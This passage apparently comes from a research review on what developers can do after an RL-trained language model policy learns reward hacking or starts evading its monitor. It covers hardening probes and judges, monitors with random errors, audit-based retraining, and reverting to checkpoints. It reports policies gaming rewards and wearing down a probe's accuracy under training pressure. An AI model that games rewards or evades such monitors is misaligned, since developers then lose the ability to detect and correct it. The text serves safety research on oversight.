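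**Hardening the monitor** is necessary when the developer can't remove the policy's opportunity to misbehave, but the new monitor may catch only the kinds of hacks seen in the last run. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty from the probe. The policy didn't learn to hack, and the probe's scores for the same text didn't drift. In seven runs with new random seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores for the same text fell by 0.32 on average. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have missed this decline.

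They also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors matched or outperformed a real probe and judge that were at least as accurate before training. A stronger judge therefore helps more if its mistakes are hard to predict than if it only scores better on a validation set. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason first helped less reliably, raising one judge's accuracy at the end of training and lowering another's.

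Retraining the policy can remove a habit it has already learned. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers and trained the policy to make the errors they found less likely. They adjusted each correction so that, in theory, it would not slow the rise in the overall acceptance rate, which means that correct answers replace the errors. On test prompts, 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% were correct when they audited a quarter.

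The task had one simple kind of hack, so the audited errors closely resembled the unaudited ones. The correction could fail if hacks vary and the audits cover only some of them. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs in a run the size of Wong and colleagues' could also require up to 25,600 checks. Mutual-information training needs no audits, but it restores evidence instead of penalizing misconduct, and more than a quarter of the outputs in the coding experiment were still hacks.

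**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** is quick and keeps what the policy learned before the evasion began. It fails if the evasion began earlier than the developer thinks, so the developer should audit the chosen checkpoint. It also fails if the developer resumes training with the same reward, because the same exploit will probably come back. Wong and colleagues found that adding easier problems can reduce hacking, so the developer could also try that before resuming.

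If no checkpoint is clean, the developer can start again and use a held-out monitor to accept or reject the new model, as in MacDermott's example. This may not help much. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* also considers a case in which 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance that the model is aligned from 1% to about 2%.

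Retraining on audit labels also makes the same audit less useful for checking the repaired policy. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that a developer's ability to measure alignment depends on what stays out of training. The developer therefore needs new prompts for the next audit, and preferably a different kind of check.
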